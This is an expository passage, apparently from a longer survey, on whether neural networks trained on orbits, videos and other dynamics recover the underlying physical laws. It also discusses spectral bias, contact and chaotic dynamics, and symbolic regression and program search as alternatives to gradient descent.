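Multiplication is harder still. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models quickly fail as the numbers get longer, and that they do better on the first digit of a product than on the last. The last digit is much easier to compute, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and `a*b%10` is shorter than `str(a*b)[0]`. So the models do better on the digit with the longer program, but that digit also varies more slowly. It usually stays the same when an input changes by one, while the last digit usually changes.

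## Do networks trained on motion recover the physical law?

Newton's law of gravitation needs only multiplication and division. In Python it is `G*m*M/r**2`, where m and M are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. That is ten characters, or 80 bits. The force changes a planet's velocity and the velocity changes its position, so a short loop that repeatedly applies the law predicts the whole orbit.

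But an orbit has another short description. If no other planet disturbs it, a planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, as Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton was born. A few numbers specify the ellipse and the planet's timing, and Kepler's equation then gives the planet's position at any moment, with no need to calculate a force.

Both programs take a few lines and make the same predictions for a single planet, so neither accuracy nor description length determines which one a network will learn. Only Newton's program contains the causal mechanism and still works when a third body is added or when the task is to calculate the force.

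### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, which did not pull on one another. The network received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. They divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network processed like words in a text.

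On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. One step ahead, the squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. It was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network would use Newton's mechanics in a new task. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, including

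F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Such a search returns a formula for any numbers it is given. The results therefore show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they do not show that the network itself uses a formula containing the cosine of a cosine.

As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples. This method contains no law of gravitation either, but it succeeded because it compared cases by the right variables.

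A planet's mass can't be inferred from its positions, because the mass has no effect on the orbit in these simulations, yet the force is proportional to the mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only r changes within a system, so a model that had learned the law could compute the other values from these two. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from their movements. Symbolic regression again found a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

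Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did badly on a smaller version of the task. Each received 450 positions and ten force values per solar system, with no hint that the values were forces. All three can write out Newton's law when asked, so failing to apply a law doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

### What the network extrapolates to

Vafa and colleagues also designed a test that is not limited to force. Their inductive bias probe examines how a network generalizes from very little data on a new task.

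They made 100 small datasets. Each dataset assigned a number to each of 100 orbits, using a randomly chosen linear function of the true state (the relative positions, velocities and masses). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other orbits. Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single set of predictions is correct. But if the copies extrapolate from the true state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar predictions from every copy, and two orbits in very different states usually should not. Instead, the copies often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

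The same test on the board game Othello suggests a reason. Networks trained on game transcripts nearly always chose legal moves, but after fine-tuning they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Training a network to predict moves rewards it only for distinctions that affect the next move. Similarly, training it to predict positions rewards computing a force only if the force helps predict positions, and using an ellipse works just as well. Vafa and colleagues generated the training orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so the program that produced the data didn't compute a force either.

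### Fine-tuning can erase the evidence

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a poor result could mean either that the network never represented the force or that the test destroyed the representation. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the network frozen, training only a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On systems outside the training range, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90. With fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

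Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the network discard features that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This could explain why three of the five wrong laws don't contain r.

Testing a network by fine-tuning it can also exaggerate what it had already learned. In a simulated supernova, the networks predicted the next state badly and the linear probe recovered little, but a fully fine-tuned network still estimated the energy fairly well because it had learned the task during fine-tuning.

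A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain information about the force, but the network may not use that information to predict the orbit. A stronger test would change the activations that encode the force and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close in space. They found that a linear fit from the released network's vectors to the coordinates explained only 86% of the variation and turned a circular orbit into four blurred clusters. They argue that without an accurate map the network can't compute distances, and so can't compute the force. Results from Internò and colleagues suggest that this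 argument goes too far, because they could read the inverse-square pattern from deeper inside a similar network.

In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the unexplained variation scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors build up during a rollout until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could do better on the largest datasets, which may be why Vafa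 and colleagues chose them.

Even with these changes, a network that saw 100 earlier positions mainly encoded the ellipse. Networks encoded the force precisely only when they saw two earlier positions. The table shows how well linear probes could read the ellipse and the force from the activations, where an R² of 1 is perfect.

| Positions the network sees | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² | Long predictions |
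|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

Two positions can be enough because, for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to add the effect of gravity. With 100 positions, it can fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, which also makes it less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the ellipse over the force.

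Liu and colleagues gave the network part of the answer by limiting its context to two positions. Picking one context length out of 100 takes less than 7 bits, but it specifies which past states directly determine the next one, much like the neighbourhoods that Guo and Liu gave their transformers. The network still had to learn how gravity depends on position.

This task was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, so two positions aren't enough to determine the next one. Measuring the acceleration, and so inferring the mass, takes a third position. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data.

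### Videos of moving balls

A network that learns from video must also find the objects before it can predict their motion. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video models from scratch on videos of simulated balls. In the simplest task, the model sees the first three frames of a ball moving at constant speed, and the rule for predicting each next frame is to repeat the ball's last displacement.

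Within the training range, the best model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives even on correct videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the range but not reliably outside it. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

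This rule is linear in coordinates, so a ReLU network could extrapolate it from suitable data. But the models received compressed images, in which the next frame is not a linear function of the earlier ones.

Kang and colleagues also trained models on slow and fast balls but none in between. When they showed a model a ball of medium speed, the model made it speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training videos, which violates the law of inertia. With a narrower gap, the models mostly got the speed right. In another experiment, all training balls were fast, but half the videos were mirror images. A slow ball that started out moving right then sometimes turned round and moved left. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training videos rather than apply a general rule.

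New combinations of familiar objects gave better results. Each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding, which makes 70 possible combinations. When the training videos covered six of them, people judged 67% of the generated videos of new combinations physically implausible. When they covered 60, with ten times as many videos, the share fell to 10%. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations had 24% of its videos judged implausible, so both coverage and model size helped.

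To find out what makes two videos similar to a model, Kang and colleagues trained one on videos of red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. After the first few frames, the ball became a blue square. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Similar tests of other pairs of attributes gave an order of priority, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape. Both "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square" are short rules that fit every training video.

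### Knowing the law but not the starting state

*World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that video generators still capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. However, newer models can follow some laws closely after further training. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained video models to 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement as input, and their training loss contained no physical equation.

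All six models reproduced resonance, where the lamp swings most strongly when the ceiling moves at the lamp's natural frequency. Five kept the lamp on the arc that its rigid rod requires, and the same five reproduced a subtler effect, that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. A pendulum released at 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement in the training videos. When testing for this effect, Li and colleagues kept the ceiling still so that the models could not take the timing of the swing from the ceiling's movement.

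The result depended on how much of the motion the models were given first. From a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only one model, Wan, produced the correct swing, in three of four runs. Another model, Hunyuan, produced videos in which the lamp didn't move. But when given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, Hunyuan continued the swing, and the period grew with the width of the swing, as it should. Hunyuan could reproduce the law but not infer the lamp's state from a still picture, so a test with only single pictures would have wrongly suggested that it had not learned the law.

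Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. This is weaker than Vafa and colleagues' requirement that the network use the law in other tasks. The test lamps were also fairly close to the training lamps, with effective lengths of 0.70 to 1.76 metres compared with 0.81 to 1.51 in training, so the results don't contradict the failures that Kang and colleagues found further outside the training range. In a more demanding test, the ceiling's movement changed halfway through a video in ways that no training video contained, and Wan followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately.

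### Building in part of the law

Another approach is to design a network that can't violate certain laws. In 2019, Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski proposed Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn one number, the energy H, as a function of positions q and momenta p. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations,

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule, the energy changes at the rate

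dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · dq/dt + ∂H/∂p · dp/dt = ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0.

This is true for any function H, so even a network with random weights conserves its own H, apart from small errors due to finite time steps. Energy conservation in such a network is therefore not evidence that it has learned the right energy. The designer supplies Hamilton's equations and chooses the variables, and the network has to learn the formula for H. For a planet of mass 1, that formula is |p|²/2 − GM/|q|. The basic design also rules out friction, so it can't describe a real lamp whose swing dies away.

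Symmetry can supply even more of the law. A general force between two bodies in space has three components, each a function of six coordinates. Suppose the force depends only on the bodies' positions, and that moving or rotating the whole system moves or rotates the force with it. Then the force must point along the line between the bodies, and its strength can depend only on their distance. For given masses, the network only has to learn how the strength varies with distance. With 100 possible values per coordinate, a table of the general force has 10^12 entries, while a table of the symmetric one has about 100.

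In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues built these symmetries and Newton's second and third laws of motion into a graph network and trained it on orbits. Symbolic regression then recovered the law of gravitation from the network, which also had to learn the masses. Vafa and colleagues cite this success as a reason to build physical knowledge into networks.

The designer supplies still more in Physics-JEPA, a video model in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026). The model estimates the initial state from images, then computes the motion with a standard numerical method for differential equations. The designer prescribes the kinetic structure of its mechanics and provides the true states and accelerations during training. Accurate predictions from such a model show that gradient descent can learn the missing part of a mechanism, but they don't show that it would have found the rest without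 help.

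## Are physical mechanisms smooth enough for gradient descent to favour them?

A swinging lamp and an orbiting planet both move smoothly, and gradient descent learns smooth functions early, a tendency called spectral bias. If most physical laws were smooth, this bias would help networks learn causal mechanisms, regardless of the length of the shortest program that describes each one. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) give reasons to expect that physical laws suit neural networks in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*

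### Low degree, near neighbours and symmetry

Most functions of a million pixels are far too complex for any network that could be built, yet networks with a few million weights classify such images well. The functions people care about must therefore be a tiny, special subset.

Lin and colleagues describe this subset using H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y), which measures how surprising the data x are if the cause or class is y. In statistical physics, H corresponds to the energy of the state x. If a network can compute H for every y, one more standard layer turns the results into the probability of each y by Bayes' rule. So the question is whether a small network can compute H.

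In physics, the Hamiltonian H is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4. The Hamiltonian of a spring is quadratic in position and momentum, and that of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4. One reason is that a smooth function looks like a low-degree polynomial close to any given point. Another is that high-degree terms tend to become negligible when we observe only large-scale variables. Physical interactions are also local, so products of distant variables drop out, and the laws are the same everywhere, so the same coefficients recur.

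Suppose x is a sound recording made up of 1,000 successive air pressure measurements. A general quadratic H then has 501,501 coefficients. Lin and colleagues count about 2,000 if only neighbouring moments interact, and three if the coefficients also stay the same over time.

To compute a polynomial, a network has to add and multiply. Its units already add. For multiplication, take a smooth activation function σ with some curvature σ″ at zero. For small u and v,

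σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u) ≈ σ″ · [(u + v)² − (u − v)²] = 4σ″ · uv,

because the constant and linear parts of σ cancel. Four hidden units can therefore multiply two numbers. If the numbers are too large for the approximation, the network can shrink them first and enlarge the result afterwards. Depth helps as well. Multiplying 32 numbers takes about 4.3 billion units in a single hidden layer, but only about 130 in a deep network that multiplies them in pairs.

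### From representing a law to learning it

Lin and colleagues distinguish between what a network can represent, how many units that takes, and how quickly it can learn the right weights. They address only the first two. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

A small network can compute some functions that gradient descent doesn't learn. With the same construction, a deep network can multiply 30 numbers using 29 multiplications, which take 116 units. If every number is +1 or −1, the product is the parity of 30 bits, which gradient descent doesn't learn from random examples.

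Low degree makes training easier when the function has low degree in the variables that the network receives. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple H generally becomes complicated if we discard some variables or observe only functions of them. In the Ising model of a magnet, for example, the energy is a sum of products of neighbouring spins, so it has degree 2. But at low temperature, the magnetisation of a very large magnet jumps from one direction to the other when the external field changes sign. Someone who measures only the field and the magnetisation sees this jump, not the quadratic law underlying it. Other phase changes, such as freezing, also look like jumps in large-scale measurements.

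### Collisions and other jumps

A rule with a jump can be very short, even though the jump contains waves of every frequency. In Python, a thermostat's rule is `T<20`, which is four characters, or 32 bits.

A function with a single jump is still made up mostly of low frequencies. A square wave, for example, switches up and down once per cycle, yet sine waves up to 20 times its own frequency account for about 98% of its variation. The rest is concentrated near the switching points. A network can therefore learn roughly where a threshold lies early in training and sharpen it later. Digital circuits are harder to learn because they can combine many switches into a function with no low-frequency part, such as parity.

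In a collision, the small unlearned part near the jump matters because all later motion depends on it. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, made collisions more or less abrupt without changing the rest of the rule. In their simplest example, a point mass falls onto springy ground. If z is its height and v its velocity, its acceleration is −9.81 above the ground and

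−kz − 2√k · v − 9.81

below it, where k is the stiffness. They trained 100 networks on soft ground (k = 100) and 100 on stiff ground (k = 2,500), with 20 training examples each, to predict a later velocity from the starting velocity. The average squared error was 413% higher on the stiff ground, although the two programs differ only in one number.

They then trained networks on slightly noisy measurements of simulated cube throws. Some extra error on stiff ground is unavoidable, because a tiny change in position can decide which way the cube tumbles. They measured this unavoidable error by running the true simulator from the same noisy measurements. On the stiffest ground, it accounted for only about half of the networks' training error. Over 50 time steps (a third of a second), networks trained on 5,000 throws onto the stiffest ground predicted less accurately than networks trained on 50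 throws onto the softest. The cube sank 12 mm into even the stiffest simulated ground, so real floors are stiffer still.

One repair is to measure the contact. Suppose a ball hits the ground with velocity v and rebounds at a fraction e of its speed. Let c be 1 if the ball touches the ground during the time step and 0 otherwise. Ignoring gravity, its next velocity is

v − (1 + e) · c · v,

which has degree 2 in c and v. Without c, the network has to learn a jump at a particular height. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson (2021), in *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, found that an idealised sense of touch was a key part of making contact learnable. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses touch sensors on robot hands in a similar way. *ContactNets* (2020) instead has the network learn the distance between surfaces, which varies smoothly, and builds in the behaviour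 of contact.

Neural networks have become much better at modelling collisions. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites graph networks that learn rigid contact, which earlier work had claimed neural networks could not do. According to *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024), after training on reasonably few real trajectories, such networks can be more accurate than a conventional simulator with fitted parameters.

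*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a simulator in which the network receives, for each point on an object's surface, the relative position and motion of nearby points on other objects. Over 100 frames, this reduced position errors by 31–35% and orientation errors by about 38% compared with earlier methods. As with the neighbourhoods in the Game of Life, the designers build in the location of direct causes. The paper still describes abrupt changes of motion as difficult for smooth predictors.

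### A known law with a fast solution

A physics-informed neural network outputs a quantity u for each place and time, and its loss measures how badly u violates a given differential equation and its starting and boundary conditions. The network doesn't have to discover this physical law, but gradient descent may still fail to find the solution.

For example, the equation ∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0 describes a pattern that moves at speed β. If the pattern starts as sin(x), the solution is `sin(x-b*t)`, ten characters, or 80 bits. In 2021, Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the error of standard networks approached 100% as β grew. At β = 30, the error fell from about 90% to about 2% when they started training with a small β and raised it gradually, so the network could represent the solution even though ordinary training had failed to find it. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed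 Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes spectral bias as a property of optimisation, not of what networks can express.

Derivatives in the loss can also work against spectral bias. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) considers an equation with a second derivative, which multiplies the wave cos(kπx) by (kπ)². In the squared loss, an error at k = 36 therefore counts about 1.7 million times as much as an equal error at k = 1. But with smooth activation functions, the eigenvalues that set the speed of learning can fall exponentially as k rises, which outweighs any power of k. *Frequency Shift Physics-Informed Extreme Learning Machine for Solving High-Frequency Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports that standard physics-informed networks often fail on rapidly oscillating solutions.

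Several fixes supply the high frequencies directly. In *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-enhanced Features*, Wu, Aguiar and colleagues (2025) pass the last hidden layer through random sine and cosine waves. For linear equations, they then solve for the coefficients of these waves exactly instead of using gradient descent. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) chooses the starting weights so that different frequencies converge at more similar rates.

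Another repair is to replace gradient descent. Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, analyse Newton and Gauss-Newton methods, which also use the curvature of the loss. Where gradient descent shrinks an error pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ, these methods replace λ by

λ/(λ + γ),

where γ is a small number that the user chooses. With γ = 0.001, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 become 0.999 and 0.91, so a hundredfold difference in speed almost disappears. Patterns with eigenvalues far below γ remain slow. The proof covers linear equations and very wide networks, and each step requires solving a system with as many unknowns as the network has weights.

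### Ten steps of a parabola

Applying a smooth law repeatedly can also produce fast waves. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is a simple model of a population that grows when small and collapses when too large. For x between 0 and 1, one step is a parabola with a single peak, which a small network learns easily.

To see what several steps do, write x as (1 − cos φ)/2, with an angle φ between 0 and π. Then

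4x(1 − x) = 1 − cos² φ = (1 − cos 2φ)/2.

Each step doubles the angle, so the state after n steps is (1 − cos(2ⁿφ))/2. As a function of x, this is a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ with 2ⁿ⁻¹ peaks. The program `for i in range(10):x=4*x*(1-x)` barely changes as n grows.

| Steps between observations | Degree | Peaks | Program in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 232 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 232 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 240 |
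| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 240 |

Suppose a network receives φ and has a kernel whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k². The ten-step wave then takes about 260,000 (512²) times as long to learn as the one-step wave. The network also needs more than a thousand examples, because with fewer, whole peaks fall between examples. A network that observes every state only has to learn the parabola, which it can then apply ten times.

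The difficulty remains even if we build in the repetition. Suppose we know that the rule is x → μx(1 − x) and only have to learn μ from states many steps later. If x starts at 0.3, changing μ from 4 to 3.99 moves the state after eight steps from 0.45 to 0.01. The loss rises and falls many times as μ varies, so gradient descent easily gets stuck. Parmar and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the difficulty of training on several steps grows exponentially with the number of steps.

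Coarse measurements can hide the rule as well. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* records only whether x is at least ½ at each of 25 steps. With μ = 4, the strings averaged 16.4 bits on a rescaled Lempel-Ziv complexity measure, compared with 16.2 for random strings. With μ drawn at random between 0 and 4, the average was 3.4 bits, because most values of μ lead to a fixed point or a short cycle. The strings at μ = 4 require long descriptions even though the rule is short, because each step reveals about one more binary digit of a random starting angle.

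Noise has a similar effect. Hamzi and Dingle (2024) found in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* that a bias towards simple strings persisted under small measurement errors but faded as the errors grew.

### Chaos and blurred forecasts

Doubling the angle also doubles any error in it, which makes the map chaotic. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps. After that, no learner can predict the state, even with the exact rule.

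In such cases, the exact rule may not even give the best score. Suppose the measured angle can be off by any amount within a range of 0.006, which is about one wavelength of the ten-step function. The true outcome could then be anywhere on the wave. Applying the exact rule to the measured angle gives an average squared error of ¼, while always predicting ½ gives ⅛. A network trained to minimise squared error should therefore learn to always predict ½.

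Training on squared error also favours blurred forecasts in weather models. If a model predicts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm occurred. Forecasts from GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lose fine detail. Christopher Subich and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to avoid this double penalty and trained GraphCast further. The finest scale at which its forecasts had realistic detail improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, so much of the blurring came from the loss rather than from an inability to learn fine scales.

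A model that makes sharp forecasts can still get the atmosphere's response to small disturbances wrong. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to the starting state in another learned model, Pangu-Weather. Such changes grow rapidly at first in physics-based models, but they didn't in Pangu-Weather. Someone relying on Pangu-Weather would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit. A bias towards smooth functions could produce this error, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

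### Rules that switch genes on

Some mechanisms outside physics have thresholds and are still simple by the network's measures. In Boolean models of gene regulation, each gene is on or off, and a rule computes its next state from the states of the genes that regulate it. Ajay Subbaroyan, Olivier Martin and Areejit Samal (2022) collected 2,687 such rules from published models. Rules that can be written with each input appearing only once, and rules with low sensitivity, were much more common in this collection than among random functions.

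For example, a gene might be on if at least one of two activators is present and all three repressors are absent. The average sensitivity of this rule is 0.69, compared with 2.5 for a typical random function of five inputs and 5 for parity. Its negation is a read-once DNF, the kind of formula that Bronstein and colleagues found gradient descent could recover.

Applying these rules repeatedly also amplifies errors less than repeating the logistic map does. Bryan Daniels and colleagues (2018) found an average sensitivity close to 1 in 67 published models. This means that flipping one gene changes about one gene at the next step, on average, so errors don't double each time.

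However, biologists wrote these models and may have preferred simple rules. Experiments that switch off one gene at a time can also miss a gene that responds only to a combination of other genes. So the rules are weaker evidence about real cells than about how people describe them.

### What to measure, and how often

Spectral bias helps when the effect changes little between neighbouring inputs in the training data. This is more likely when the mechanism has few thresholds, each cause has some effect of its own, and errors grow slowly. It is also more likely when the measurements record direct causes, such as contact, and are taken before the system's rule has acted many times.

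However, more frequent measurements can make velocity estimates less accurate. We estimate a velocity by dividing the difference between two positions by the time between them, which also divides any measurement error by that short time. With the 6.74-millisecond steps that Parmar and colleagues used, an error of 0.1 mm in the difference becomes a velocity error of about 15 mm per second. Halving the interval doubles this error, even though it makes the function smoother.

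## What changes when a learner searches for short formulas or programs directly?

Some learners search directly through formulas or programs and prefer the shorter ones, instead of adjusting weights by gradient descent. They can find some rules that networks miss, such as parity, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length.

### Evolving formulas

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression. This is the kind of formula search that Vafa and colleagues applied to their orbit model's predictions. PySR represents each formula as a tree, with operators such as × and ÷ at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. By default, a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree. Newton's law of gravitation, with r² written as r × r, has four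 operators and five tips, so its complexity is nine.

PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It repeatedly draws 12 formulas from a population, usually picks the best and makes a changed copy. The change might replace + with ×, insert a new operator or turn a whole branch into a constant. Occasionally PySR swaps branches between two formulas instead. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population, not the worst, so that descendants of one early success don't fill the population. The score penalises formulas whose complexity is already common, which keeps both short and long formulas in the search.

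Between rounds of evolution, PySR simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants with a standard gradient-based method. Random search chooses the structure, and gradients help choose the numbers. Fast waves remain hard to fit because gradients can lead to the wrong frequency. Suppose the data come from sin(1000x), with x between 0 and 2π, and the search has already found the form sin(ωx). The error has a dip around ω = 1000 that extends only about 0.7 to either side. If ω starts outside that dip, following the gradient usually leads to a wrong value, so a random mutation has to land in the dip.

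When its search ends, PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. The error typically drops sharply up to some complexity and barely improves after that, so a formula near that point is a sensible choice. Two-part MDL is a way to make this choice by minimizing the total number of bits needed to encode the formula and its errors.

### The number of candidates

Program synthesis applies direct search to code. The simplest method tries programs from the shortest up and returns the first that reproduces all the examples. There are 2^L bit strings of length L, so at 30 bits there are about a billion candidates. A computer that tests a million per second needs 18 minutes to try them all, and about 36,000 years for all strings of 60 bits. Some programs run forever, so the search can't wait for each one to finish before trying the next. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proposed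 giving each program a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−L). This finds an L-bit program that runs for t steps after about 2^L · t steps in total.

Practical systems build programs from meaningful operations instead of raw bits. They also discard any fragment that gives the same results on the examples as a shorter one. Suppose a language has 30 symbols, including `sum`, `%` and 2. Parity is then a tree with four nodes, which can be filled in only 30⁴ = 810,000 ways. A computer can test them all in about a second, and 40 random examples would eliminate almost every wrong one.

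That success depends on the language. If it offers only AND, OR and NOT, parity takes on the order of a hundred gates, and enumeration is hopeless. Formula trees have a similar weakness because they lack loops. With ordinary arithmetic, ten steps of the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) make a tree of 6,139 nodes, since each step uses the previous result twice. If the operators include cosine and its inverse, 13 nodes are enough:

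(1 − cos(1024 · arccos(1 − 2x)))/2.

Cranmer leaves this choice of language to the user. A special function that particle physicists use daily may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids, so PySR lets users add operators and define their own measure of complexity.

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that equation discovery is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The problem is hard even when there is a single data point, with inputs a₁, …, a_n and output T all whole numbers, and addition is the only operator. An exact formula is then a sum of inputs, with repeats allowed, that equals T. Deciding whether one exists is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

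This result concerns the worst case, and natural laws might be easier to find. But *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) reports that every known kind of symbolic regression recovers fewer formulas as the formulas get more complex.

### Formulas against networks

The main advantage of a correct formula is that it works outside the training range. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with Newton's law of cooling,

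T(t) = T_env + (T₀ − T_env) · e^(−kt).

A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of cooling data matched them well but later predicted temperatures below that of the room. PySR's formula, fitted to the same data, extrapolated more reliably. A ReLU network would make the same kind of mistake as the polynomial if it continued in a straight line with the curve's slope at 35 minutes. For a cooling constant k, its prediction would reach room temperature after a further 1/k minutes, or 20 minutes for k = 0.05 per minute, and then keep falling.

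Formula search can also work with very little data. Aldeia and colleagues test it on Kepler's third law with only six measurements. If each value has three digits, an unrelated formula would match all six by luck about once in 10^18 tries, so even a search through a billion formulas would rarely find a false match. Each constant the search can adjust leaves roughly one fewer measurement to check the formula against. A flexible network, by contrast, can fit the six points in endless ways.

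Noise can hide part of a law from any learner. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which look alike for large x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000. With 1% noise, including it shortens the encoded data by about 0.0015 bits per measurement. The extra code `+log(x)` takes 56 bits, so two-part MDL favors including it only after about 37,000 measurements. A few measurements at x = 0.1 would reveal the logarithm.

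Most comparisons of methods use SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues introduced in 2021. On its ordinary tables of data, several symbolic methods predicted more accurately than a standard multilayer network. Its other part tests whether a method recovers known physics formulas. When La Cava and colleagues added noise to this test, genetic searches and symbolic methods based on deep learning did about equally well. An ordinary network has no recovery rate because it doesn't output a formula.

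SRBench had flaws. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) repeats a criticism that the evenly spread input values in its physics data poorly reflect real measurements. Aldeia and colleagues point out that half of the datasets without a known formula were variations on one artificial family, so they ran 25 algorithms 30 times each on 24 more carefully chosen datasets. No algorithm was best on all of them. They also mention a separate test in which most of 12 methods did poorly on problems from cosmology.

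Kahlmeyer and colleagues object that the new SRBench still ranks methods by predictive accuracy, which a wrong formula can achieve within the training range. Their own benchmark counts only formulas that are algebraically equivalent to the true one. Its test formulas are secret and randomly generated, so a language model is unlikely to have seen them in its training text.

### A perfect network that training abandons

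When a network fails to learn a short rule, the search may have missed it, or another solution may score better on the objective. Researchers can tell which by building a perfect network by hand and checking whether it scores better than the trained one.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) compared a hand-built LSTM with trained ones on strings of n a's followed by n b's. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps. The hand-built one counts up for each a and down for each b, and works for every n. They trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network saw at most 21 a's per string in training and was correct up to n = 72, but it failed at n = 73 because its count was slightly off.

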